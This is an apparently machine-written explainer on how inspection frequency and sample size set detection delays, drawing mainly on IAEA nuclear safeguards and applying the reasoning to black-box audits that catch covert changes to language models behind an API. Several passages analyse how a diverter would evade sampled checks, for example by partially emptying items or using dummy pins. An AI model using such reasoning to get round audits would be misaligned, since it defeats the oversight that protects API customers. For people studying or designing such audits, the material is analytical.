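# How inspection frequency and sample size determine how long a covert change goes undetected

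## Detection latency and what sets it

Detection latency is the time from the start of a covert change to its detection. It becomes a problem wherever people can verify something only occasionally and in part.

Suppose a hall holds 100 steel casks of spent reactor fuel, each closed with a seal, and somebody secretly breaks one seal. An inspector comes every three months and checks 25 seals at random. The break goes unnoticed until the inspector happens to pick that cask, which may take one visit or many.

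Real stores look much like this. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010) takes a hall of 80 to 190 casks as representative of the stores at German nuclear power plants. Inspectors there check a random sample of seals every three months and verify the whole inventory once a year. They rely on seals and cameras because the fuel cannot be verified directly once it is in a closed cask. Each seal takes about five minutes to check, and a one-day visit may leave only two to three hours for work inside the hall, enough for 24 to 36 seals. Inspectors check a sample because all 100 seals would take more than eight hours, or three to five such visits, and time near the casks adds to the radiation dose of inspectors and staff. Even one cask holds enough plutonium to be a concern, with 19 fuel elements containing roughly 5 kg each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets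 the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which the making of an explosive device cannot be excluded, at 8 kg.

### The wait and the misses

The delay is the wait for the next inspection, plus one more interval for each inspection that misses the broken seal.

The wait for the next inspection depends on the inspection interval, T, which is three months here. If the seal breaks at a random moment, the wait averages a month and a half. If it breaks just after the inspector has left, the wait is the full three months. A larger sample does not shorten the wait, because even an inspector who checks all 100 seals comes only once every three months.

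The chance of missing a change depends on the sample. The hall has N seals (the population), and the inspector checks n of them at each visit (the sample size). The number of altered items, r, is the number of broken seals. With N = 100, n = 25 and r = 1, the broken seal has a 25 in 100 chance of being in the sample. Avenhaus and Krieger derive this from the general law for drawing items without putting them back, which reduces to n/N for one broken seal and gives a higher chance for several. The chance that one whole inspection reveals an existing change is the detection probability, p, here 0.25. The non-detection probability, β = 1 − p, is 0.75.

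Each miss adds a full inspection interval to the latency. Suppose a seal breaks on 1 February, inspections fall on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, and only the October sample includes the affected cask. The latency is eight months: two months until the first inspection, plus three months for each of the two misses. If the inspector draws a fresh random sample at each visit, the chance of two misses in a row is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, and the chance of four in a row is about 0.32. Without a yearly inventory, nearly a third of broken seals would therefore go undetected through a year of quarterly checks.

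All this assumes that the inspector recognises a broken seal on sight. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) classes a seal check as an attributes test, one with a yes-or-no result, and notes that people often assume a mistake rate of zero to simplify the calculation. The glossary has separate entries for the probability of selecting a defective item and the probability of identifying it as defective, and detection requires both steps. For a single check, detectability, d, is the altered share, r/N, times the chance that the test recognises an altered item. For one broken seal in 100 and a perfect test, d is 0.01. If the inspector overlooks one broken seal in ten, d falls to 0.009, and p for the sample of 25 falls from 0.25 to 0.225. Even when d is very small, an inspection with enough checks can have a good chance of finding the change.

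Inspectors may have evidence besides seals, and Avenhaus and Krieger point out that β can stand for the whole visit. If two kinds of check fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their β values. Adding a camera review that on its own misses a break 80% of the time would lower β from 0.75 for the seal check alone to 0.60 for the visit. This modest gain disappears if whatever defeats the seal check also defeats the camera.

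The false alarm probability, α, is the chance that an inspection reports a change when there is none. Avenhaus and Krieger set it to zero for the cask store because inspectors can immediately clear up an apparent fault, such as an item in the wrong place. When the evidence consists of measurements with random error, α cannot be zero, and the IAEA generally keeps it around 1% to limit the number of false anomalies to investigate. The choice of α affects latency indirectly because, for a given amount of data, a stricter alarm threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

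Detection latency also depends on which event counts as detection. In the store, inspectors who find a broken seal can in principle check the cask's contents at once. Avenhaus and Krieger contrast this with a fuel fabrication plant, where uranium passes through as gas, powder and pellets. An interim inspection there can turn up an anomaly, such as a gap between reported and measured data, but the inspectors cannot conclude that material is missing until they close the material balance at the end of the year. The first anomaly may therefore appear months before a firm finding.

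### Average, worst case and 95th percentile

Even under a fixed schedule, latency depends on when a seal breaks and which seals happen to be sampled. Average latency is the mean over all those possibilities. Worst-case latency is the longest delay the schedule permits. The 95th-percentile latency is the delay that 95% of changes do not exceed. The table gives all three for one broken seal among 100, assuming that it breaks at a random moment and that the inspector always notices it if it is in the sample.

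| Schedule | Average | 95th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 seals every 21 months | 10.5 months | 20.0 months | 21 months |
| 25 random seals every 3 months | 10.5 months | 31.3 months | no limit |
| 25 random seals every 3 months, but all 100 at every fourth visit | 4.3 months | 10.6 months | 12 months |

Either of the top two schedules would find broken seals within 10.5 months on average, but their longest delays differ. The 21-month full count finds every break within 21 months, because it misses nothing and the only delay is the wait for the next inspection, which can't exceed T. Under the quarterly sample, one break in twenty goes undetected for more than two and a half years. Most of the delay under this schedule comes from misses, and any number of inspections in a row can miss a break, so the inspector can never be sure of having found it by a given date.

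A guaranteed worst case doesn't determine the average either. A schedule with only a full count once a year has a worst case of 12 months, the same as the schedule in the bottom row, but its average is 6 months instead of 4.3.

"Worst case" can also refer only to when the change starts, which causes some confusion. Avenhaus and Krieger calculate the average latency for someone who breaks a seal right after the yearly inventory, the worst moment for the inspector. In their example, each quarterly check covers half of the 100 seals, so it misses the broken one with probability 0.5, while the yearly inventory misses nothing. The average latency is 1.88 quarters, or about 5.6 months. But in one case out of eight, all three quarterly checks miss the broken seal, and it goes undetected for the full 12 months. Because one in eight is more than one in twenty, the 95th percentile is also 12 months,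 over twice the average.

Assuming a pessimistic start time for the change makes sense if the other side knows the inspection dates and plans around them. Inspectors can make this assumption without accusing anyone. Avenhaus and Krieger quote a comparison with airport security, which works only if staff treat every handbag as one that might contain something forbidden, without suspecting any particular passenger.

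If every extra day does about the same damage, the average detection delay is a fair guide to the total harm. If the damage comes at a deadline, a large share of cases can run past it even when the average delay is well within it. For diverted nuclear material, the deadline is the conversion time, the estimated time needed to turn the material into the metal components of a weapon.

### Timely detection and the risk of early detection

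Most of this reasoning grew out of nuclear safeguards. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons obliges states without such weapons to accept verification by the IAEA, which negotiates the individual agreements from a model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Paragraph 28 sets two aims for safeguards. Inspectors should achieve "timely detection" if a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material, and the risk of being caught early should deter states from trying. Other paragraphs provide for random sampling and seals, and require the agency to keep the number and timing of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. The model text plainly accepts some detection latency, since it does not aim for continuous, complete verification everywhere.

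Paragraph 28 contains no numbers. In an overview from the early 1980s, the IAEA listed four quantities that someone must set before inspections can be planned or judged: the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false alarm probability. It added that these values do not follow from physical or technical axioms, and that choosing them has to involve policy.

"Detection time" has two meanings in the literature. Avenhaus and Krieger use it for the time that actually passes between the start of an illegal activity and its detection, which is the detection latency. In the current IAEA glossary, it means an estimate of the time available for detecting a step on the way to a weapon, which planners use to decide how often to inspect. Detection is timely when the latency does not exceed this estimate.

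Deterrence is harder to measure. The IAEA argued in its overview that the risk of detection should be large enough that a state bent on nuclear weapons would prefer another route, such as openly withdrawing from the treaty on three months' notice, over secret diversion. It conceded that detection might not be a meaningful risk to a state that expected no effective sanctions to follow. In its glossary, the IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", but expects it to rise with the agency's ability to detect. Avenhaus and Krieger faced the same difficulty because a full model would need the operator's gains and losses from cheating, which practitioners have not estimated. As a "second-best approach", they use detection time as the stake, which the operator wants to lengthen and the inspector wants to shorten. This makes the problem calculable, but the results describe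 delay, and any conclusion about deterrence requires further assumptions about what happens after detection.

Paragraph 28 covers diversion "for purposes unknown" as well as diversion to weapons. Inspectors therefore have to establish that material is gone but, as the IAEA has explained in its Bulletin, need not work out what anyone does with it.

### The same problem behind a model API

A company that offers a large language model usually keeps it on its own servers and sells access through an API, which lets customers' programs send text and receive answers. The company can change the model at any time. Customers see only the answers, so any check they make is a black-box audit, done without access to the servers or the model's weights (the numbers set by training). In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) study how an ordinary user could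 notice a change.

Chauvin and colleagues list many changes a provider might make to a model. It can fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples, or put it through more reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. It can quantize the model, storing the weights with less numerical precision, which saves money but may reduce quality. It can substitute a distilled model, a smaller one trained to imitate the larger. Or it can keep the same weights and rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each user's text. Answers can also change unintentionally, because of different chips or software versions, or a routing error that sends requests to a misconfigured server. Chauvin and colleagues aim to detect a change whatever its origin, as with diversion for purposes unknown.

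Both deliberate and accidental changes have happened. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates caused modified system prompts to go live in Grok, the chatbot on X. In the same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

The terms used for the cask store mostly apply to a model as well. The auditor records the model's answers to certain prompts as a baseline, then repeats the prompts at intervals of T and compares the new answers with it. The prompts in one round are the sample, n, which is again limited because each query costs money. The altered items are the prompts to which the changed model responds differently. But the auditor cannot count the population, as they could with casks, because the possible prompts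 are practically endless. A provider can also restore the old system prompt before the next check, whereas a broken seal stays broken. And even an unchanged model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, because it normally picks its words partly at random. The auditor has no equivalent of opening the cask to confirm whether a different answer reflects a real change, so α has to stay in the calculation.

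If each request at the peak of the Claude bugs had an independent 16% chance of going wrong, a user who sent 20 requests had a 97% chance of receiving at least one affected answer. Customers were sending vastly more than 20 requests every day, so too few checks can hardly explain a delay of weeks. More likely, few people were comparing the answers with a baseline, or a degraded answer looked too much like an ordinary weak one.

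## Deciding which change must be caught, and how soon

Whether checking 25 seals every three months is enough depends on the smallest change that matters and the longest tolerable delay in detecting it. In the hall of 100 casks, a check of 25 random seals finds a single broken seal with probability 0.25. If the smallest change that matters is ten broken seals, the same check finds at least one of them with probability 0.95. An inspector who checks all 100 seals every three months will find every broken seal, but if a thief needs only a month to turn the contents into a weapon, the inspector will find only one break in three in time.

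Paragraph 28 of the model safeguards agreement left both targets open. The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts set up in 1975 to advise the IAEA, proposed values for them in 1977. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, criticises those values but notes that the panel offered them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements.

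### The IAEA's two numbers

The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to define how large a change must be caught. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors. These amounts include an allowance for losses in conversion and manufacturing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest masses that can sustain a chain reaction.

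The tolerable delay is based on the conversion time. When the IAEA estimates this time, it assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested the processes with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. It does not count the time needed to move the material to the conversion plant or to assemble the finished weapon.

The advisory group used these times to derive timeliness goals, which set how often inspectors should visit. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) lists the goals as one month, three months and one year.

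| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same in irradiated fuel | same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

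Irradiated fuel gives inspectors more time than metal does because someone must first separate the plutonium or uranium from highly radioactive waste. Low-enriched uranium gives them even more time because it needs further enrichment. The detection goal for both materials equals the longest time in the conversion range, while the goal for metal is three to four times the conversion time.

### Abrupt and protracted diversion

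The IAEA calls a diversion abrupt when a state removes a significant quantity of nuclear material (8 kg for plutonium) in a single action, or a smaller amount that is a large fraction of the declared stock. A diversion is protracted when small removals add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period, the time between two full inventories, usually a year.

Suppose a plant operator removes 8 kg in twelve equal monthly portions of about 670 grams. An inspector who visits monthly to look for a missing significant quantity will probably not notice one portion. The loss may show at the end of the year, when the operator measures everything in the plant and compares the result with the opening stock plus receipts minus shipments. The difference is the material unaccounted for. Carlson and colleagues explain that inspectors use this figure to judge whether a protracted diversion has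 occurred, and use the interim visits to rule out an abrupt one. A yearly balance could also reveal an abrupt loss, but possibly a year late, and the metal could be made into weapon parts within ten days.

The IAEA therefore splits its inspection goal for a facility into a quantity component, which covers the whole balance period, and a timeliness component, which covers abrupt diversion during the year. Inspectors can achieve one without the other. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a paper from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reproduces the agency's results for 2000. Inspectors fully attained the timeliness component at eight of nine enrichment plants, but the quantity component at only six.

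*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives the detection deadlines for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium as one month after an abrupt diversion and one year after the start of a gradual one. A state that spreads the removals evenly over the year doesn't have a full significant quantity until the end of it. Diversions at intermediate rates are harder to catch in time. A state that takes 2 kg of plutonium a month, starting just after the inventory, has a significant quantity (8 kg) after four months, when the next balance is still eight months away. To catch this in time, inspectors would have to detect losses well below a significant quantity at the interim visits, or add up the discrepancies from one visit to the next.

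### Planning for each state separately

Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA developed the Safeguards Criteria, which fix the type, frequency and intensity of checks for each kind of facility. The agency based them on the assumption that any state might be able to convert diverted material, whatever else the agency knows about that state. Since the early 2000s, it has increasingly planned safeguards for each state as a whole, a shift that began after inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear sites in Iraq.

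Under this approach, analysts map the steps by which a particular state could obtain weapon material, considering six factors that include the state's nuclear industry and its cooperation with inspectors. They then set performance targets. The IAEA's example is the required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain period. Such a target still needs an amount and a deadline, but the deadline can differ from state to state, and the planning documents are internal. Cochran quoted the three timeliness goals from an earlier edition of the IAEA's glossary, but the 2022 edition defines the timeliness component without listing them. According to FDD, however, inspectors under the newer guidelines must still meet minimum goals for quantity and timeliness.

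A longer interval can be reasonable if the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities. The short conversion times assume that secret plants are ready. If they aren't, the state would have to build them after the diversion, which would give inspectors more time. Kuperman and colleagues object that this relies on the agency being able to find every secret plant, and on nobody shipping the material to a second country for processing. The objection is serious because confirming that a country contains no hidden plant is much harder than counting casks. They welcome less predictable visits but oppose any weakening of the accounting at declared facilities. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, compares the favourable finding to preferred-traveller status, which a clever state might seek because fewer inspections follow.

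### The dispute over the numbers

Cochran and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argue that the IAEA's significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large. They estimate that a highly capable designer could get a one-kiloton explosion from 1 kg of plutonium or 2.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. Someone with little technical skill who wants 20 kilotons would need 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of uranium, before any losses in manufacturing. The IAEA's 8 kg for plutonium is close to what this less skilled builder would need, but far more than an expert would need.

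The effect of lowering the significant quantity from 8 kg of plutonium to 1 kg depends on the facility. In the cask store, a single cask holds many times 8 kg, so inspectors would have to detect even one opened cask under either threshold, and the number of seals to check would not change. In a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder, they would have to find a loss one-eighth as large.

Inspectors already struggle to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, one significant quantity. The advisory group recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95%, with a false alarm probability below 5%. Kuperman and colleagues apply this standard to a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1%. They calculate that the smallest loss accounting would reveal with 95% probability is 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

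If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the same figures imply that a loss of 8 kg raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. 246 kg corresponds to 3.29 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 75 kg, and a loss of 8 kg shifts the expected result by only about a tenth of that. To keep false alarms at 5%, inspectors must set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 123 kg. Seals and cameras help, but they can't cover all the pipes, pumps and tanks. Weekly inventories would in theory catch an abrupt loss of 8 kg, but a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week.

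Cochran also questions the timing. He accepts 7 to 10 days as a realistic conversion time for metal, and by his reconstruction, Los Alamos finished the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He is puzzled that the timeliness goal is a month. If inspections were perfect and monthly, and a diversion happened at a random moment, the inspector would arrive within ten days only a third of the time. Cochran would also shorten the conversion time for spent fuel in any state with a reprocessing plant of pilot size or larger. Such a state could instead take plutonium that the plant had already separated, with little risk of detection.

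A shorter inspection interval would not solve the whole problem, because Cochran considers even a month too short for diplomacy. The IAEA's staff must report to its Board of Governors, which must then report to the UN Security Council. The tolerable detection latency is therefore the time to harm minus the time needed to respond. If conversion takes 10 days and a response takes 60, the result is negative, and no inspection schedule can be fast enough. For low-enriched uranium with a conversion time of a year, the same response time would leave about ten months for detection. Roberts sees the lack of agreed penalties as a further weakness.

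The IAEA's conversion times include some safety margin, because few states would have every plant ready and tested, and even those would need extra time for transport and assembly. The agency also has limited resources. Roberts reports that the number of significant quantities under safeguards grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while inspection days stayed roughly constant. UN policy held budgets to zero real growth. Cochran adds that member states resisted more frequent inspections.

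Accounts differ on how often the agency met its own goals. Roberts writes that it rarely did, but the IAEA's figures for 2000, as FDD reproduces them, show that inspectors fully attained the timeliness component at 85% of facilities with plutonium or highly enriched uranium and the quantity component at 88%. For that year, these specific figures carry more weight than his general statement. But they measure whether inspectors completed the required work on time, not whether they would have caught a diversion. Roberts believes that the agency formally met its timeliness goals in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya while all four pursued illicit nuclear work, and that it detected the violations only in North Korea. The IAEA has since stopped publishing the results in this form, so outsiders can no longer follow the trend.

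Inspectors also need access to keep to a planned interval. In late 2025, Space War reported that the IAEA had gone five months without access to Iran's stock of near-bomb-grade uranium and called its verification "long overdue". The traditional goal is to detect diversion of separated highly enriched uranium within one month. The IAEA (2025) warned that the longer it could not verify Iran's declared stocks, the greater the risk that it could not rule out diversion.

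### Iraq's plan to divert its reactor fuel

Iraq nearly put these numbers to a real test. In mid-August 1990, soon after the invasion of Kuwait, its leaders ordered officials to divert highly enriched reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards, aiming to have a bomb within six months. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, reconstructs the plan from IAEA reports, Iraqi documents, interviews and his own part in the later inspections.

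A fuller copy of the report, on exportcontrols.info, lists the fuel. Iraq had 175 highly enriched elements. Before use in a reactor, they contained 39.5 kg of uranium, including about 33 kg of uranium-235, or 1.3 significant quantities. But 68 of the elements were highly irradiated and hard to process. The fresh and lightly irradiated elements, which Iraq planned to process first, held only about 22 kg of uranium-235, slightly less than one significant quantity. Albright's projections for Iraq assume a weapon with 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or about 14 kg of uranium-235. On that assumption, the easier fuel could have supplied a bomb without amounting to a significant quantity, which supports the critics. But the Iraqi engineers planned to make the metal in small buttons of about 250 grams, a method with high losses, so the IAEA's allowance for losses was realistic in this case.

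The IAEA's conversion times, however, were much shorter than Iraq could manage. The IAEA allows one to three weeks for fresh fuel and one to three months for irradiated fuel. Iraq spent five months preparing the equipment, which was ready on the eve of the Allied bombing in January 1991. Workers had cut the ends off a single fresh element and extracted no uranium. At the planned rate of one element a day, recovering all the uranium would have taken almost six months more. Several inspectors estimated that Iraq might have finished a device between the middle and the end of 1991. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* quotes a US intelligence estimate that Iraq would need six months to a year once it had the uranium.

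If the work had gone ahead at that pace, inspectors who counted the fuel every month would have found elements missing long before a bomb was ready. Even counting every three months would probably have been enough. The margin would have been smaller if Iraq had built and tested everything before the order came. Dissolving the fresh and lightly irradiated elements at one a day would then have taken 107 days, and an IAEA inspector thought Iraq could have worked faster.

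Counting the fuel could not have revealed the preparations, because none was missing until January. Outsiders learned of the plan only after General Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programme, defected in August 1995, five years after the order. By then the fuel was no longer at risk of diversion. The IAEA had located most of the safeguarded material soon after the war, including irradiated fuel that Iraqi staff had buried in farmland during the bombing. The case supports the IAEA's caution about conversion times, but we can't tell from it whether inspectors would have detected the diversion, because the war stopped the plan so early.

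### Setting both targets for an AI model

An auditor who checks a language model through its API needs the same two targets. The significant quantity would correspond to the smallest change in behaviour that matters, and the conversion time to how long a changed model would take to do harm.

The IAEA defines the significant quantity by its consequence, a possible bomb, rather than by what its instruments can measure. An auditor could do the same by choosing a behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions or recommending insecure code, and stating how large an increase is tolerable. A test that detects any change, like the one Chauvin and colleagues seek, may flag a harmless software update. A model could also pass a crude test while giving dangerous answers to a few rare questions.

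Nuclear material takes days or months of work before it can do harm, whereas a changed model can give a harmful answer to the next request. If the harm comes from many bad answers adding up, an auditor could set a limit on their total number. For a hypothetical service that handles a million requests a day, the auditor might accept at most 1,000 altered answers before someone stops them.

| Share of answers altered | Altered answers per day | Time until the limit |
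|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 days |

The number of days a change takes to reach the limit is the limit divided by the number of answers altered per day, which is daily requests times the altered share. A larger change is easier to notice but reaches the limit sooner. If the provider replaces the model every 100 days, a change that affects fewer than 1 in 100,000 answers never reaches the limit. That share then corresponds to the significant quantity in nuclear safeguards, and the 100 days correspond to the material balance period. As with nuclear material, someone could also make the change in steps that are each too small to matter alone, so the auditor has to keep comparing the model with an old baseline.

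The response time must be subtracted from the tolerable delay here too, but it could be much shorter than in the nuclear case. A provider that accepts the finding may be able to restore the previous version within hours. If the provider disputes an outside auditor's finding, the auditor may need weeks to persuade it, or may only be able to warn customers.

The calculation doesn't work if a single answer can cause the harm. A model can leak a password or run a destructive command on a customer's computer in seconds, and no plausible interval between audits is that short. Audits can still limit how often the harm recurs, and the risk of discovery may deter a provider from making the change, but preventing the first case requires controls that act before the answer is sent.

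## Choosing how many items to check

An inspector first chooses the smallest change that matters and how likely a single visit should be to reveal it, then calculates the sample size by counting the ways a sample can miss that change.

### The chance of missing every altered item

Suppose two of the 100 seals in the cask store are broken and the inspector checks 25 at random. The visit fails only if both broken seals are among the 75 unchecked ones. The first has a 75 in 100 chance of being unchecked. If it is, 74 of the other 99 seals are also unchecked, so the second has a 74 in 99 chance. Multiplying the two chances gives β = 0.56, so p = 0.44.

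For the general formula, write C(N, n) for the number of different sets of n items that an inspector could draw from N. Of these sets, C(N − r, n) contain no altered item. If every set is equally likely, the chance of missing the change is

β = C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric law. For one altered item it reduces to (N − n)/N, which gives the familiar p = n/N.

Solving the formula for n is awkward by hand, so planners use an approximation. With r altered items, β is a product of r fractions, like the two in the example. When r is small compared with N, the fractions are nearly equal and β is roughly (1 − n/N)^r. Rearranging this gives

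n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r))

Avenhaus and Krieger use this version for the cask store. The table compares it with the exact answer for 100 seals and a detection probability of 0.9.

| Broken seals (r) | Checks needed, exact | Checks needed, approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 69 | 69 |
| 5 | 37 | 37 |
| 10 | 20 | 21 |
| 20 | 10 | 11 |

To have a 90% chance of finding a single broken seal, inspectors must check 90% of the seals. If ten are broken, checking about a fifth gives the same chance of finding at least one. The approximation errs slightly toward checking too many items. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that it gives at most three more checks than the exact formula in all cases relevant to safeguards. That excess hardly matters for seals, but it might when each check requires a laboratory analysis.

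Inspectors do not know r in advance, but they can work it out from the amount of missing material they need to detect. In a technical manual on statistics, the IAEA (1982) divides that amount by the average content of one item. In one of its examples, a fuel plant holds 12,000 items with 20 kg of uranium each, and inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg. Anyone who takes that much has to empty at least 75 items, so the formula gives a sample of 470. Another example is a store with 360 containers of powder, each holding 0.375 kg of plutonium. A loss of 8 kg would empty about 21 of them, and the sample is 48. The plutonium store needs far fewer checks, but they cover 13% of its items, compared with 4% at the uranium plant.

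The manual assumes that a diverter empties as few items as possible, since each additional empty item gives the inspectors another chance to find one. It also counts a single defective item in the sample as detection. An inspector who required two would need a larger sample.

A sample size based on the items' average content can be too small, because a diverter can choose the fullest items. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) study this problem in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, using a model in which the contents vary at random. For example, suppose 100 containers hold 2 kg of plutonium on average, so a diverter who wants 8 kg would be expected to empty four of them. A random sample of 44 containers then includes at least one of the four with probability 0.91. If a few containers hold 4 kg, the diverter needs to empty only two, and the probability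 falls to 0.69.

### Large populations and the 3/d rule

When a fixed share of the items is altered, inspectors do not need a proportionally larger sample for a larger store. The next table gives the number of checks needed for a 90% chance of detecting the change.

| Population (N) | 1% altered | 10% altered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 205 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 227 | 22 |
| Unlimited | 230 | 22 |

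When 10% of items are altered, the required sample is two checks larger for an unlimited population than for a population of 100. The difference is small because each random check has about a one in ten chance of finding an altered item, whatever the population size. A small population needs somewhat fewer checks because the inspector never draws the same item twice, so each clean item removed raises the altered share of the rest.

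If instead the number of altered items stays at ten while the population grows, the sample has to grow almost in proportion, from 20 items in a population of 100 to 205 in 1,000 and about 2,060 in 10,000. Nuclear inspectors usually face this less favourable case because the significant quantity does not grow with the size of the store.

When the population is very large, removing one item hardly changes what is left, and every check has the same chance d of revealing the change. The chance that n checks all miss is then (1 − d)^n, and

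p = 1 − (1 − d)^n

For small d, (1 − d)^n is close to e^(−dn). Since e^(−3) is just under 0.05, about 3/d checks give a 95% probability of detection. If each check has a 1% chance of revealing the change, that means 300 checks (the exact answer is 299). A 90% probability takes about 2.3/d checks, and 99% takes about 4.6/d. The rule also works for populations that nobody can count, such as the possible prompts to a language model.

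In a small population, the 3/d rule can greatly overestimate the number of checks needed. If one seal in 100 is broken, the rule gives 300 checks, but 95 would be enough.

An inspector can also use the rule to interpret a run of clean checks. After 300 clean checks with a perfect test, an altered share of 1% or more is hard to believe, because the inspector would have detected it at least 95% of the time. A share of 0.1% remains quite possible, since 300 checks would miss it about three times out of four.

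### Quick tests and precise tests

Testing items again helps if the inspector misses altered ones at random, but not if the change is too small for the test to detect. An inspector who overlooks one broken seal in ten has only a 90% chance of finding a single broken seal among 100, even after checking them all. A second, independent check of every seal raises that chance to 99%.

Safeguards inspectors sort changes by size for this reason. In a gross defect, all or most of an item's declared material is missing. In a partial defect, a substantial fraction is missing, and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is. The IAEA manual gives the example of tipping a container to feel whether its weight is about right. This might reveal that a container is less than half full, but not that a third of its powder is gone.

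Inspectors can use a crude test on many items and a precise one on few, because anyone who wants to evade the crude test has to take less from each item and therefore alter more items. In the store of 360 powder containers, 48 crude checks give a 95% chance of catching somebody who empties containers completely. Somebody who takes at most half of each container must open about 43 of them to collect 8 kg. By the same formula, inspectors then need to measure only 25 containers with a precise instrument for the same 95% chance.

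Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues work this out for spent fuel that is still under water, before it goes into casks, in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (2019). Their main example is a pond with 2,500 fuel assemblies, each a bundle of 96 thin fuel pins containing 2 kg of plutonium in total. Inspectors have three instruments. A handheld viewer shows the faint blue and ultraviolet glow of irradiated fuel in water, and a digital version measures the glow with a camera and software. The third, a gamma tomograph, is an underwater ring of radiation detectors that staff have to move each assembly into. Based on field trials, Krieger and colleagues assume that each instrument always detects a removal above a certain size and never detects a smaller one.

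| Instrument | Time per assembly | Smallest removal recognised | Assemblies to check for p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld viewer | 3 seconds | all 96 pins | 172 |
| Digital viewer | 1 minute | 29 pins | 543 |
| Gamma tomograph | 7 minutes | 1 pin | 379 |

The numbers in the last column come from the diverter's best options. To collect 8 kg while escaping both viewers, the diverter can take at most 28 pins from each assembly and so has to open 14. Inspectors must check 379 of the 2,500 assemblies with the tomograph to have a 90% chance of including at least one of those 14. Taking one pin from each assembly would be worse for the diverter, who would have to open 384. To escape only the handheld viewer, the diverter can take 95 pins from each assembly, leaving one, and needs to open only five. The tomograph and the digital viewer must then cover 922 assemblies between them, which leaves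 543 for the digital viewer. If the diverter empties four assemblies completely, all three instruments can detect this. Together they must cover 1,094 assemblies, so the remaining 172 go to the handheld viewer.

An experienced inspector would need about 53 hours for this plan's measurements alone, 44 of them with the tomograph. Using the tomograph on all 1,094 assemblies would take about 128 hours. Krieger and colleagues consider even 53 hours unrealistic. Lowering the required detection probability from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the time to 17 hours.

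Inspectors can check nearly every item with a quick test and still be likely to miss a diversion. Krieger and colleagues considered a pond of 2,000 assemblies with 4 kg of plutonium each, where inspectors use the handheld viewer on 1,980 and the tomograph on 20. The detection probability is only about 3%, because the diverter leaves one pin in each of three assemblies and the handheld viewer cannot tell them from full ones. Replacing the handheld viewer with the digital one, which has intermediate precision, reduces the number of tomograph measurements needed for 90% detection in this pond from 1,072 to 560.

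These plans depend heavily on the assumed thresholds. They also do not account for dummy pins whose material gives off a signal similar to that of spent fuel. If no instrument can distinguish such a pin from a real one, d is zero and a larger sample does not help. Krieger and colleagues also assume that the diverter takes the same number of pins from every altered assembly. In the one mixed case they tried, with 4 pins missing from some assemblies and 30 from others, detection was more likely than planned, but they did not establish whether this holds in general.

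Very small losses spread over many items are also hard to detect, because measurement error may hide each one. Inspectors can add up the differences between declared and measured values across a group of items. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* finds this method better suited to bias defects than judging each item separately.

### Random selection and strata

The formulas assume that every set of n items is equally likely to be the sample. If the operator knows which 25 seals the inspector will check, breaking one of the other 75 carries no risk of detection. Checking 99 seals would be no better than checking 25 if the operator knew which one would be left out.

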